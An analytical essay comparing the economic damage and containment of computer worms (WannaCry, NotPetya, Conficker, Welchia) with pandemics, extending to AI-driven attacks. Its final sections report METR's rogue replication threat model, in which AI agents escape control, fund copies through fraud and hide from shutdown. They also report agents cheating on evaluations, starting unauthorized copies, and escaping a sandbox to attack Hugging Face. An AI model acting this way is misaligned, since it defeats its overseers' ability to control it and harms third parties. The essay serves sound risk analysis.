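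Other places did worse. Spain had plenty of land and few people, and economic historians have found that income per person fell there. In Egypt, according to the historian Stuart Borsch, the plague left too few people to maintain the irrigation system, and farming collapsed. GDP per person is a poor measure of how bad a pandemic was, because by that measure the Black Death was an economic success in England.

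### What the worms of 2017 cost

The largest published figures for worms are among the least believable. Johansmeyer's list of major attacks includes $65 billion for SoBig in 2003 and $67 billion for MyDoom in 2004. Estimates for SoBig at one congressional hearing in 2003 ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Many of the early figures came from a consultancy, mi2g, that kept its method secret and benefited from the publicity. In its figures, damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey of several hundred American organizations found growth of only 1.6-fold. Halstead and Righetti suspect that the figures from before 2005 are at least ten times too high, so they base their own estimates on the two worms of 2017.

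The economists Matteo Crosignani, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva identified eight large companies that the NotPetya worm hit outside Ukraine and Russia, including Merck, FedEx and Maersk. These companies reported $1.8 billion in losses. The economists then compared the profits of 233 of their customers with those of similar companies that had no such supplier. By this comparison, the customers lost about $7.3 billion, which brings the total to $9.1 billion, or about $12 billion in today's money. Suppliers of the eight companies showed no clear loss.

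This total could be too high or too low. When one company can't deliver, its competitors often sell more, and some sales are only delayed. The skin-care company Beiersdorf, for instance, said €35 million of its sales had moved to the next quarter. But the study leaves out governments, hospitals and all of Ukraine, where three-quarters of the infections were. Correcting for Ukraine raises the total to about $17 billion. The direct losses may also be understated, because Merck alone later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers.

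A second method gives a much lower figure. Ukraine's finance minister said that NotPetya had cost the country 0.5 percent of its GDP, or about $560 million, which is $1,100 per infected machine. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary" at the time. Halstead and Righetti raised the per-machine cost for richer countries in proportion to income and got $2.6 billion worldwide. They trust the first method more and settle on roughly $10 billion.

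Nobody has added up individual companies' losses from WannaCry. If each infected machine cost as much as in the NotPetya attack, the total would be about $4 billion. This is probably an upper limit, since WannaCry did less damage to each machine. Scaling up from a study that estimated the cost to English hospitals at £6 million gives about $1 billion. But the British government's estimate for the health service was £92 million, about 15 times as much, so the $1 billion figure is little more than a guess.

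### How the worst case differs

Both worms could have done far more damage with modest changes. Halstead and Righetti describe three:

- WannaCry could have lacked its kill switch.
- NotPetya could have searched the internet for victims, as WannaCry did.
- Either worm could have used a flaw for which no patch existed yet.

A longer delay before the payload ran would also have added to the damage, though it would have made the worm harder to write.

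Halstead and Righetti tried three rough calculations of what such worms might have cost in 2017 and compared the results with the scenarios that Lloyd's published in 2019:

| Method | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- |
| WannaCry spreads for 2 to 13 more hours at the same cost per machine | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| The world loses 0.5 percent of GDP, as Ukraine reportedly did | $408 billion |
| Owners replace 5 percent of the world's computers at $500 each | $25 billion |
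| Lloyd's scenarios of 2019 | $85 billion to $193 billion |

The figure of $25 billion appears to be an arithmetic error. Five percent of 2 billion computers is 100 million, and replacing them at $500 each would cost $50 billion. The $25 billion figure also excludes all losses other than the cost of replacing computers.

The highest figure, $3.9 trillion, depends on the unrealistic assumption that WannaCry would have reached all 400 million susceptible machines. Costs also don't rise in proportion to infections, because a company that loses a tenth of its computers may already have to close, so losing the rest adds less damage. For these reasons, Halstead and Righetti put the worst case at about $100 billion. They think it would be hard to do much more damage today, since Windows and defensive software have improved, and use $150 billion as a rough upper limit.

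Their argument about proportions can also work in the other direction. A few victims can hire outside experts and send customers to competitors, but if most companies in an industry stop at once, there are too few experts and working competitors to meet the demand. None of the first three methods includes this effect, so $100 billion is a less reliable upper limit than it looks.

Most of the direct cost in the Lloyd's scenarios comes from interrupted business. Cleaning up each machine costs $350, and ransoms add little because owners pay to unlock only 4 percent of the machines. The total is about $2,600 per machine, compared with roughly $15,000 for NotPetya.

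In the costliest scenario, the worm also deletes backups, yet the cost per infected company is $315,000, compared with $317,000 in the similar scenario where backups survive. The total is higher only because more companies are infected. Losing backups should make each infection much more expensive, so Lloyd's figures are a poor guide to the damage from a worm that permanently destroyed data.

### GovAI's model and survey

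To estimate the risk in a given year, Halstead and Righetti divide possible attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable governments. For each class, they multiply the chance that an attacker is able to launch a destructive worm by the chance that at least one is willing to:

p = capability × willingness

chance of an attack = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₅)

expected damage = chance of an attack × damage per attack

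If professional hackers working alone have a 0.1 percent chance of developing an elite exploit and a 10 percent chance of managing the rest of the work, and there is an 85 percent chance that one is willing, then *p* is 0.0085 percent. If AI raises the chance of developing the exploit to 25 percent, *p* becomes 2.1 percent. At $100 billion per attack, the expected damage from this class rises from about $9 million to $2.1 billion a year. With all classes included, the model implies that such AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with wide margins of error.

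The model doesn't account for the number of attackers, which Halstead and Righetti acknowledge as a weakness. In the example, each hacker has a 2.5 percent chance of success. If ten tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 22 percent. The model also counts only the first major attack of the year.

They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting political events. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered in July and August 2025, and thirteen superforecasters and four experts answered a second round in December and January. The sample was small, and they chose the experts for convenience. Some of the experts had also commented on drafts of the report.

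Respondents considered two scenarios for 2026. In the first, AI stopped improving. In the second, anyone could download a model without safeguards that let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit. These are the median answers from the first round:

| Forecast for 2026 | AI stops improving | AI supplies elite exploits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion, experts | about 12% | 41% |
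| Same, superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all destructive worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The superforecasters' 5 percent fits the record, since one worm in the 17 years from 2009 to 2025 cost that much, but their expected damage is far higher than past losses. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, which averages less than $1 billion a year over the same period, and Halstead and Righetti call the survey's figures of $10 billion and $15 billion implausible. Small chances of enormous losses explain part of the difference. Both groups gave about a 0.1 percent chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, and a 0.1 percent chance of losing $3 trillion adds $3 billion to the expected damage.

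The survey is partly out of date because both rounds took place before Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026. AI kept improving, so the left-hand column no longer describes 2026. The right-hand column is more useful because respondents were told to assume the capability. However, it describes a model that anyone could download without safeguards, and Anthropic did not release Mythos that way.

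### The CrowdStrike failure and an attack on payments

The cost per machine can be checked against the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024. Parametrix, which insures against computer outages, estimated that the failure cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Its chief executive suggested about $15 billion worldwide. That is about $1,800 for each of the 8.5 million affected machines, close to the Lloyd's figure for a worm. Most of the machines lost no data and needed only a repair by hand, so a lower cost than NotPetya's makes sense.

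Insurers paid only a small part of this, so insured losses are a poor measure of total damage. Parametrix expected insurance to cover 10 to 20 percent of the large companies' losses, or $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. Early estimates of insured losses worldwide ranged from $0.4 billion to $3 billion. Many policies don't pay for the first several hours of an outage.

Lloyd's (2023) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled a scenario with far larger losses. Attackers disrupt a major payment system used by financial companies, and the world loses $3.5 trillion in GDP over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States, $470 billion in China and $200 billion in Japan. The total is an average of three versions of the scenario, weighted by their probability. The mildest costs $2.2 trillion and the most extreme $16 trillion, which implies about $9 trillion for the one in between.

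Lloyd's gives the mildest version a 3.3 percent chance of happening within five years but also calls it a 1-in-30-year event. These figures can't both be right, because an event that happens once in 30 years on average has about a 16 percent chance of happening within five. The probabilities are therefore less useful than the loss estimates, though those come from a model that no real attack has tested. Companies worldwide were paying just over $9 billion a year for cyber insurance, so it would take almost 400 years of premiums to cover the average loss.

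### Comparing like with like

The table divides the IMF's $13.8 trillion for COVID-19 by each of these costs.

| Event or scenario | Cost | COVID-19's lost output divided by this cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WannaCry | $1 billion | 14,000 |
| NotPetya | $10 billion | 1,400 |
| CrowdStrike failure | $15 billion | 900 |
| Worst-case worm, Halstead and Righetti | $100 billion | 140 |
| Costliest worm scenario, Lloyd's 2019 | $193 billion | 70 |
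| Attack on payments, average | $3.5 trillion | 4 |
| Attack on payments, extreme version | $16 trillion | 0.9 |

Most of these ratios are probably too small. The costs of worms and outages include companies' lost revenue, but a shop that closes for a day still has its goods and can sell them later, so GDP would fall by less than the shop's lost revenue. Spending on repairs adds to GDP, although it leaves nobody better off than before the attack.

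Only the last two rows measure cost the same way as the IMF, but a better comparison for them is the future human pandemic that Lloyd's and Cambridge also modeled, using the same measure and the same five-year period. According to Lloyd's (2024), that pandemic would cost $13.6 trillion on average, with a range of $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion. On average, it costs 3.9 times as much as the attack on payments. The ratio is 3.3 for the mildest versions and 2.6 for the most extreme.

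Worms and pandemics differ more in deaths than in economic damage. The worm in the Lloyd's scenarios of 2019 reaches at most about a fifth of any sector. If it reached a fifth of the world's hospitals, the American hospital data would imply 15,000 to 24,000 deaths. COVID-19's death toll in 2020 and 2021 was 600 to 1,000 times as large, but its lost output was only about 70 times the cost of the worm.

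### What it would take to match COVID-19's cost

COVID-19's lost output equals about 15 percent of a year's world production, or 55 days' worth. A worm could cause the same loss by stopping a large share of the economy briefly or a smaller share for longer:

| Share of world output stopped | Time needed to match COVID-19 |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 3.6 months |
| 25% | 7 months |
| 10% | 18 months |
| 5% | 3 years |

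NotPetya's largest victims were mostly back at work within weeks. If the worm really cost Ukraine 0.5 percent of its GDP, a worldwide attack would have to be 30 times as costly relative to the economy to match a pandemic that cost 15 percent of world GDP. Infecting more machines wouldn't be enough, because NotPetya reportedly wiped a tenth of Ukraine's computers, and wiping all of them would be only ten times as many.

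At NotPetya's cost of $15,000 per machine, a worm would have to infect about 920 million computers, nearly half of all those in the world, to match the pandemic's economic damage. At the Lloyd's figure of $2,600, it would have to infect 5.3 billion, more than twice as many as exist. If it infected 73 million, as in the costliest Lloyd's scenario, each infection would have to cost $189,000. The worm would therefore have to stop services that uninfected companies also depend on, or destroy something that nobody could replace.

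Payments are the most plausible target of the first kind, because a company with working computers still can't pay its staff or suppliers if its bank can't move money. But people can improvise, as they did in Ireland in 1970, when a strike closed the main banks for about six months. People kept writing checks, shops and pubs accepted them from customers they knew even though nobody could cash them until the banks reopened, and the economy kept growing. This would be harder now, since few people write checks and many purchases are from strangers online. The Irish banks also still had everyone's account records when they reopened.

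Permanent loss of those records would be much worse than a long closure. If a worm destroyed every copy of a large bank's accounts, or of a country's land register, courts could spend years deciding who owned what, and lenders might refuse to lend in the meantime. The worm would have to reach backups at many institutions, including copies kept offline, before anyone noticed. No worm has done this to even one large national bank, so there is no recorded cost on which to base an estimate.

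## How outbreaks are stopped and what can be restored

The lasting harm from an outbreak depends on how soon people stop it and how much they can repair afterwards. Health authorities isolate the sick, vaccinate the healthy, trace contacts and treat patients. Security teams do the equivalent for computers when they disconnect machines, install patches, search logs and reinstall software. Most of these computer measures work better than their medical counterparts, but a fast worm leaves very little time to use them.

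### Isolation and disconnection

Isolation shrinks an outbreak if it starts before the average host has infected one other. With β as the infection rate, that means:

time until isolation < 1/β

An outbreak shrinks when each case infects fewer than one other on average. With an R0 of 2.5 over seven infectious days, a person with COVID-19 infects 0.36 others a day, so isolation has to begin within about 2.8 days of the person becoming infectious. A copy of the Code Red worm infected about 1.8 machines an hour, so it had to be disconnected within 33 minutes. A copy of the Slammer worm infected about seven machines a minute, so it had to be disconnected in less than nine seconds.

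Disconnecting a computer from the network isolates it more completely than quarantine isolates a person. A disconnected machine can infect others only through something like a USB stick, while a quarantined patient still needs care from people who might catch the disease. But people often disconnect their machines too late. NotPetya crippled Maersk's network within seven minutes and did most of its damage within an hour, according to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. The Ukrainian post office tried to shut down its computers after discovering the worm but still lost most of them.

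Halstead and Righetti expect that a worm like WannaCry, without its kill switch, would have slowed substantially after infecting a third to a half of the vulnerable machines, giving defenders more time. But under the logistic model, with their doubling time of 1.2 hours, the infected share of those machines would have risen from half to 90 percent in less than four hours.

Disconnecting systems also does harm, as lockdowns do. During the WannaCry outbreak, 46 English hospital trusts that had no infections reported disruption, partly because staff had shut down email and other systems as a precaution.

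### Vaccines and patches

Chinese scientists published the genome of SARS-CoV-2 on January 10, 2020. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days, but testing and manufacturing took most of the year. On December 2, Britain authorized the first vaccine to pass a large trial, 327 days after the genome appeared.

Microsoft patched the flaw behind WannaCry on March 14, 2017, 59 days before the worm appeared. Worms usually appear after the patch, as Slammer did by six months and Conficker by four weeks. One reason is that a patch, unlike a vaccine, helps attackers by showing them where the flaw is. Claude Mythos turned one patch into a working exploit in 31 minutes.

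The delay with software comes mostly after the remedy exists. Halstead and Righetti collected the available figures on how quickly users install patches:

| Interval | Time |
| --- | --- |
| COVID-19 genome to first authorized vaccine | 327 days |
| First authorized vaccine to a first dose for half the world | about 11 months |
| Patch release to half of users, various programs, 2008–14 | 15 to 268 days |
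| Patch release to 90 percent of users, same programs | 129 to 799 days |
| Patch release to 80 percent of Microsoft Exchange mail servers, 2021 | 10 days |
| Patch release to WannaCry | 59 days |

One estimate from the older data is that half of users typically take about 100 days to patch. If owners patch at a steady rate, the share still exposed after *t* days is 0.5^(t/100), which gives 66 percent after 59 days. Some machines still had the flaw when NotPetya arrived, 105 days after the patch, even though WannaCry had been in the news for six weeks.

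Patching is probably faster now, but the evidence is poor. Owners of Exchange servers had a special reason to hurry in 2021, because hackers were already using the flaws. For Windows, Microsoft has published inconsistent figures of 90 percent patched after a week and 80 to 90 percent after a month. Halstead and Righetti think 90 percent of users of a popular program would install a patch within two weeks to three months, which still leaves many machines unpatched. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reports that even government-linked hackers often get in through flaws that the victims had not patched in time (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

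Once installed, a patch that works blocks an exploit completely, and an extra copy costs almost nothing. COVID-19 vaccines needed factories, freezers and nurses, and their protection against infection faded within months. But vaccination can also protect people who haven't had it, because an outbreak can't grow once enough others are immune:

share that must be immune = 1 − 1/R0

An outbreak with an R0 of 2.5 starts to shrink once more than 60 percent of the population is immune. Code Red had an R0 of about 22 if each infected machine stayed online for 12 hours, so owners would have had to patch 95 percent of vulnerable machines to stop its growth. For Slammer, the figure is 99.8 percent even if infected machines stayed online for just one hour. Patching most machines therefore protects those machines and slows a fast worm, but the worm can still reach most of the others.

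### Tracing and the Conficker worm

Contact tracers rely on what patients remember. A computer can keep a log of every connection it makes, which should be far more reliable, but a worm that controls the machine can delete that log, as NotPetya did. Logs are also less useful against a worm that scans at random, because each copy contacts thousands of machines and infects very few of them.

Defenders traced machines infected with Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, by predicting where they would look for instructions. Each machine used the date to calculate a list of web addresses to check. Analysts worked out the same lists in advance, and a group of about two dozen technology companies, along with universities, registered or blocked the addresses before the worm's author could use them. Infected machines then contacted the group's servers, which revealed where the machines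 were.

The author responded in early 2009 with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, in the domains of more than a hundred countries, and let infected machines pass updates directly to one another. The group then needed help from the organizations that run those domains. *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010), published by ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, describes a containment effort that lasted nearly a year.

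According to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*, the group considered its biggest success to be keeping the worm's author from controlling the infected machines. This may be slightly generous, because ICANN's chronology records that another variant became active on already infected machines on April 1, 2009, while the blocking continued. The author evidently could still reach some of those machines, probably through the direct connections. Nobody publicly identified the author, despite a $250,000 reward from Microsoft.

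The group's biggest failure was that it couldn't clean the infected machines. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*, Conficker turned off Windows updates and antivirus software, so the usual tools couldn't remove it. Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* (2011) reports that millions of machines were still infected in January 2011, more than two years after the patch.

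Most people who catch a respiratory virus clear it within weeks without treatment. But a computer stays infected until somebody cleans or discards it, and an owner who notices nothing wrong has little reason to do either.

### Welchia, the worm meant as a cure

One way to reach such machines is to release a program that enters them as the worm did and repairs them. Someone tried this in August 2003. About a week after the Blaster worm, also called Lovesan, began spreading through a flaw in Windows, a second worm, Welchia, began using the same flaw. Welchia deleted Blaster and downloaded Microsoft's patch, according to ESJ's *State Department Blames Welchia Virus for Shutdown* (2003). Its author also programmed it to delete itself at the start of 2004.

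Welchia searched for machines so aggressively that it clogged networks. It brought web services on 50,000 US Navy and Marine Corps computers almost to a standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). The Navy had tested the patch for a month and was about to install it. A Navy captain said of this caution, "Usually, it rewards you; sometimes it penalizes you." Welchia also disrupted visa processing at the State Department and forced Air Canada to check in passengers by hand, according to Smarter MSP.

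ESJ wrote that Welchia, which was supposed to remove Blaster, entered only machines that already had Blaster. That is hard to reconcile with Smarter MSP's report that Blaster had not infected the Navy at all, because Welchia disabled the Navy's network.

Nicholas Weaver (2003), a security researcher at Berkeley, called the Navy's troubles the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. A slower version might have avoided the congestion, but it would have reached fewer machines before Blaster did. It would still have installed a patch without the owner's permission or any check that the machine's other programs would keep working, and its author couldn't have recalled it if something went wrong.

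Medicine has a self-spreading remedy with a better record, the oral polio vaccine. It contains a live, weakened virus that can spread from a vaccinated child to others and protect them too. Where vaccination rates are low, the weakened virus can circulate long enough to regain its ability to cause paralysis, and in most recent years such strains have paralyzed more people than wild polio has. The vaccine has still prevented far more paralysis than it has caused, but researchers tested it for years before using it widely, whereas Welchia had no large test before it was released onto other people's networks.

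### How Maersk rebuilt its network

An administrator can restore an infected computer by erasing the disk, reinstalling the software and recovering the data from a backup. Maersk did this on a very large scale after NotPetya. A doctor can treat an infection, but can't replace the patient's body with a clean copy.

Maersk's hardest problem was Active Directory, the Microsoft system that records who may use which parts of a network. The company kept copies in offices around the world as backups for one another, and the worm wiped all of them at once except one. According to Halstead and Righetti, who cite a book by the journalist Andy Greenberg, the surviving copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the machine offline shortly before the attack.

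Maersk's former security chief gave a slightly different account in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* (2025), saying that the company jet picked up the drive and a local administrator in Lagos, Nigeria. Greenberg's account may explain the confusion, because in it an employee from Ghana flew the drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague. In both accounts, Maersk had tens of thousands of computers and recovered its network from one hard drive that had survived by luck.

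Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, work that would normally take six months. He called it "a heroic effort", according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. CIO Dive reports that shipping volume fell by only 20 percent in the meantime because people kept moving containers without computers. Deloitte, which helped with the recovery, says in *Delivering sustainable transformation* that rebuilding everything took five weeks, so ten days was probably the time needed to get the most important systems working.

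Maersk also had a lot of outside help. Its former security chief remembered 10,000 people coming from Deloitte and IBM, but that number is doubtful because Deloitte counts just over 130 of its own staff. Maersk borrowed cloud engineers from companies that the worm had not hit. In a digital pandemic, those companies would need their engineers themselves.

If recovery everywhere took as long as Maersk's, this would put a low limit on deaths. Suppose a worm put the whole world in the condition of Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, where the death rate rose by 13 percent, and services returned after five weeks. Then the number of deaths would be:

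58 million × (35/365) × 0.13 = about 720,000

That is 5 percent of COVID-19's death toll. Those people could not be brought back, but the deaths would mostly stop when the machines worked again. Five weeks is optimistic for the whole world, because Maersk had electricity and could buy new computers from suppliers that still functioned.

### When restoration fails

Restoration needs a clean copy, working hardware and people who can reach both. A worm could remove any of these.

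Backups fail if the worm can reach them. Maersk's copies of Active Directory protected it against the loss of one office, but not against a worm that attacked every office at once. Copies on disconnected disks are much safer, although a worm that waits for months before doing damage could get into those too. The owner would then have to choose between restoring an infected copy and going back to a very old one.

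Some software can break physical equipment. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a worm that probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant by changing how fast they spun. Its payload activated only where it found particular industrial controls, so it did almost nothing to other machines. Such damage is slow to repair, but causing it across many types of equipment is much harder than erasing disks.

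The NotPetya worm scrambled the data on disks but left the hardware intact, so most owners could presumably have reinstalled Windows on the same computer, even if their files were gone. Reports of destroyed computers can therefore be misleading. For example, a Ukrainian official said that NotPetya had wiped 10 percent of the country's computers and that about half of those were beyond repair.

An outbreak can also disable the tools people need to fight it. HIV kills cells that organize the immune response, and the Conficker worm turned off updates and antivirus software. Updates also can't reach a machine if a worm's traffic has clogged the network. A power company needs communications to restart its grid, and telephone networks need power. Engineers can work around this mutual dependence with batteries, generators and radios, as long as someone prepared them beforehand.

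### Whether AI worms escape these measures

*'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) described a cheap AI worm like the University of Toronto's but noted that not all experts were alarmed.

Patching one flaw would not stop a worm that looks for a weakness in each machine. Suppose a worm knows ten ways into a machine, and owners have closed each one on 90 percent of machines. If the gaps are independent, only 0.9^10, or 35 percent, of machines would have all ten closed. If owners close each one on 99 percent of machines, 90 percent would be safe. In practice, gaps tend to cluster on badly run machines, so more would be safe than this calculation suggests. But some of the weaknesses in the Toronto test were default passwords, which owners have to change because patches don't fix them.

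The claim is still too pessimistic if it means that ordinary defenses are useless. Every method the worm used to break in had a known remedy, but against such a worm defenders have to apply all the remedies instead of only the most urgent one.

An AI worm that carries its own model also has no central point that defenders can shut off. WannaCry stopped when a researcher registered one web address, and an AI company can close the account of an attacker who uses its servers, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from machines that already have it. Conficker's later versions had a similar advantage, since they could pass updates between machines. Unlike Conficker, however, an AI worm needs access to machines that can run its model. In the Toronto network, only 5 of the 33 machines were supposed to have GPUs, and disconnecting those five would have left the other copies without a model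 unless they could reach one elsewhere.

Isolation should work much better against AI worms than against Slammer, because AI worms spread so slowly. The Toronto worm doubled every 38 hours on average, so defenders would have had about 55 hours to disconnect each infected machine, or somewhat less early on, when the worm spread faster. For a replicator that doubles every three days, they would have more than four days. Either is long enough for a person to read an alert and act on it. Modern security software might also detect a single machine scanning a network, unless the worm scans slowly.

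Text-borne infections call for sandboxes and warning text instead.

### What AI-assisted attacks look like so far

Attacks by people who use AI agents are the best available evidence on how these defenses hold up outside a laboratory. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* describes a wave of such attacks since September 2026. The attackers combined programs designed for testing a company's own security with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding that these tools worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly, learned at once from failed attempts and cost little to run.

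It also found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Good security practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks, and they were noisy and therefore easy to detect, although future tools might be stealthier. This supports the view that patching and monitoring still work. But the finding is about attacks that people directed, not self-replicating ones, and about the tools that ordinary criminals had in the autumn of 2026.

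More capable models already exist. A week later, the NCSC told all organizations to reconsider their risk (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026). Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute has built, on a simulated network with no planted flaws. The NCSC now advises organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Patching within hours would have stopped most past worms. But it leaves no time for the month of testing that the US Navy wanted in 2003, and an untested update can do serious damage, as CrowdStrike's faulty one did.

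### The balance between attack and defense

Researchers usually define this balance by cost. In the version that Halstead and Righetti use, it is a ratio:

ratio = what the defender spends / the least an attacker must spend for a given chance of success

If a company spends $1 million on security and an attacker needs to spend $100,000 for an even chance of getting in, the ratio of defense to attack spending is 10. If AI reduces the attacker's cost to $20,000 and the company's spending stays the same, the ratio rises to 50, which means AI has favored attack.

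A higher ratio doesn't always mean more attacks. Halstead and Righetti give the example of AI that helps only the most capable governments find exploits. Worms might become cheaper for these governments relative to defense, but the total risk falls if they hardly ever want to release one and software companies use the same AI to fix flaws. The balance also differs between targets. A spy agency attacking a government's secret network faces different odds from a criminal attacking a small business.

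For worms, they expect AI to help attackers first and defenders later. AI can find flaws for both sides, and it can write exploits for attackers and patches for defenders. It does less to get users to install those patches, so each new flaw stays dangerous for perhaps two weeks to three months. After 6 to 12 months, defenders should start to benefit as AI-checked software replaces older versions. Large attacks also push people to improve their defenses, as the worms of the early 2000s did.

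Another reason attackers benefit sooner, according to David Chismon of the NCSC, is that an AI agent can easily tell whether an exploit worked, while success in defense is harder to measure. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, but a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to approve each important defensive step, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. This matters most against a fast worm, because approval could take longer than the outbreak.

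In its annual review, the NCSC nevertheless expects defenders to keep the long-term advantage, because they own the systems and can monitor and change them, though it says this will take investment. Some evidence supports this expectation. Linux maintainers patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month in 2026, and a British government pilot that used AI to search the government's own networks found hundreds of possible problems, some of them critical. But neither figure shows how quickly problems were fixed after they were found, and systems remain vulnerable until then.

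Giving defenders a powerful model before anyone else could shorten the dangerous period. Halstead and Righetti asked survey respondents about a four-month head start for large software companies and vetted researchers, followed by release to everyone. The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected this to reduce the risk from worms, but respondents disagreed about how much, and several doubted that four months was enough. Older figures suggest that it could be slightly too short. Software companies took an average of 52 days to fix the serious flaws that Google's researchers reported in 2021. If users then took three months to install the patches, the whole process would last almost five months.

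A head start and better new software do little for devices that never receive updates. Many cheap TV boxes and cameras never had any patches, or stay in use for years after their makers stop releasing patches. Anthropic's researchers expect small self-replicating models to use these devices, and often the only remedy is to unplug the device.

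## What changes when the replicator can plan

Health workers eradicated smallpox partly by finding each new case and vaccinating the people around it. The virus could not respond, so it kept spreading along the same contacts until it ran out of people to infect. An AI agent facing a similar campaign could look for machines that defenders were not watching, or stop spreading for a month. A pathogen has no aims, so the comparison with disease understates what an agent could do on purpose.

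The most important difference for the death toll is that an agent can choose its targets. A worm that spreads at random mostly infects machines that don't keep anyone alive. An agent could look for the few companies that many hospitals or pharmacies depend on. The faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted hospitals worldwide by accident, without anyone targeting them.

An agent could also earn or steal money, deceive people and divide work among its copies. An ordinary worm's author can program every copy to act on the same date, but the copies can't change the plan when part of it fails.

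Planning also makes an agent dependent on things Slammer never needed. Every decision requires a language model, so somebody has to pay for the computing power or the agent has to steal it unnoticed. An agent that earns money has to deal with customers, banks or victims, and any of them may report it.

### The rogue replication threat model

In November 2024, METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, the first detailed account of this danger. In its scenario, AI agents first get out of human control, for example because someone steals or releases their model. They then earn money and use it to rent or buy computers to run more copies. They spread the copies over many hidden sites so that authorities can't shut them all down. Once there are enough copies, they could do serious harm.

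METR found no decisive barrier to a population of self-replicating software that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. Such a population could earn money, for example, through email fraud in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment. METR estimated that 5 percent of that market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

The size of the population depends on how much computing power this money buys. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per GPU, $200 million pays for about 11,000 GPUs for a year. If each GPU could run ten agents, about 110,000 agents could work at once. At ten agents per GPU, a few hundred GPUs would be enough for the low end of METR's range, and a million agents would need 100,000 GPUs.

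Income limits such agents much as contacts limit a virus. If each copy spends its profit on starting new ones, then:

new copies per day = (daily income − daily running cost) / cost of starting a copy

R0 = new copies per day × days until someone shuts the copy down

Suppose a copy earns $30 a day, costs $20 a day to run and needs $30 to start another. Its $10 daily profit pays for a new copy every three days. If it survives for 30 days, R0 is 10. If defenders shut down each copy within three days, R0 is at most one and growth stops. Growth also stops if income falls to $20 a day, which could easily happen as copies compete for the same customers or victims. Stealing computing power is cheaper than renting it, but theft gives the computer's owner a reason to investigate.

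Researchers at METR disagreed about how serious the threat was, and the group later gave it lower priority. A good argument for that choice is that dangers involving criminals or the agent's own developer would probably come first. Any agent capable of supporting a large hidden population of copies would also be very useful to both. Criminals already have money and bank accounts, and the developer has far more computing power than an agent could hide.

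Since 2024, agents have become able to break into easy targets and install working copies of open-weight models. METR has studied whether AI systems could start unauthorized copies inside the companies that build them. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that an agent might start such copies without any wish to survive, because developers train agents to solve problems by whatever means they can find, and more computing power helps with almost any problem. METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks".

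### Agents that spread as files

An agent that copies only its instructions and notes, and not its model, is very small. In OpenClaw, these files take up about 50 kilobytes, which is 130 times the size of the Slammer worm but a millionth of the size of a 54-gigabyte model. Anyone can download the rest of the program, and the agent can pay an AI company for each query to a model. To copy itself, it needs a cheap server, an account with an AI company and some money.

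In 2026 this led to warnings that agents might spread as files well before any AI system could steal its own weights. The first such agent might have an owner who stopped paying attention or who released it deliberately. Some hosting companies offer small servers for free, and agents have already tried to earn money from odd jobs, prediction markets and new cryptocurrencies, with mixed results. Each copy could also rewrite its own files, which would create variation for natural selection to act on.

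Model providers can cut off a self-replicating agent by closing its account, and only a few companies sell access to models that handle long tasks well. But a provider first has to recognize the agent. Providers process tens of trillions of tokens a day, and the agent's queries may look much like those of any other automated customer.

Another reply is that the first self-replicating agents would be clumsy. Agents often fail the tests that websites use to keep out bots, and those that use commercial models tend to stop and ask their owner for permission. Early failures would give defenders time to study the problem before it spread widely.

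Both replies are convincing for agents that rent the best commercial models. They are weaker for agents that can use an open-weight model, because no company can withdraw the model and anyone can train it to stop asking for permission. These agents again need a GPU, but they can rent one. Early cases would probably cause fraud, spam and wasted computing power, much as ordinary computer viruses do.

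### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit known software flaws. The company had loosened the usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and meant to keep every agent isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and about 700 attacked the AI model website Hugging Face. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than 70,000 messages and files, along with records of about 1,300 agents' actions and written reasoning.

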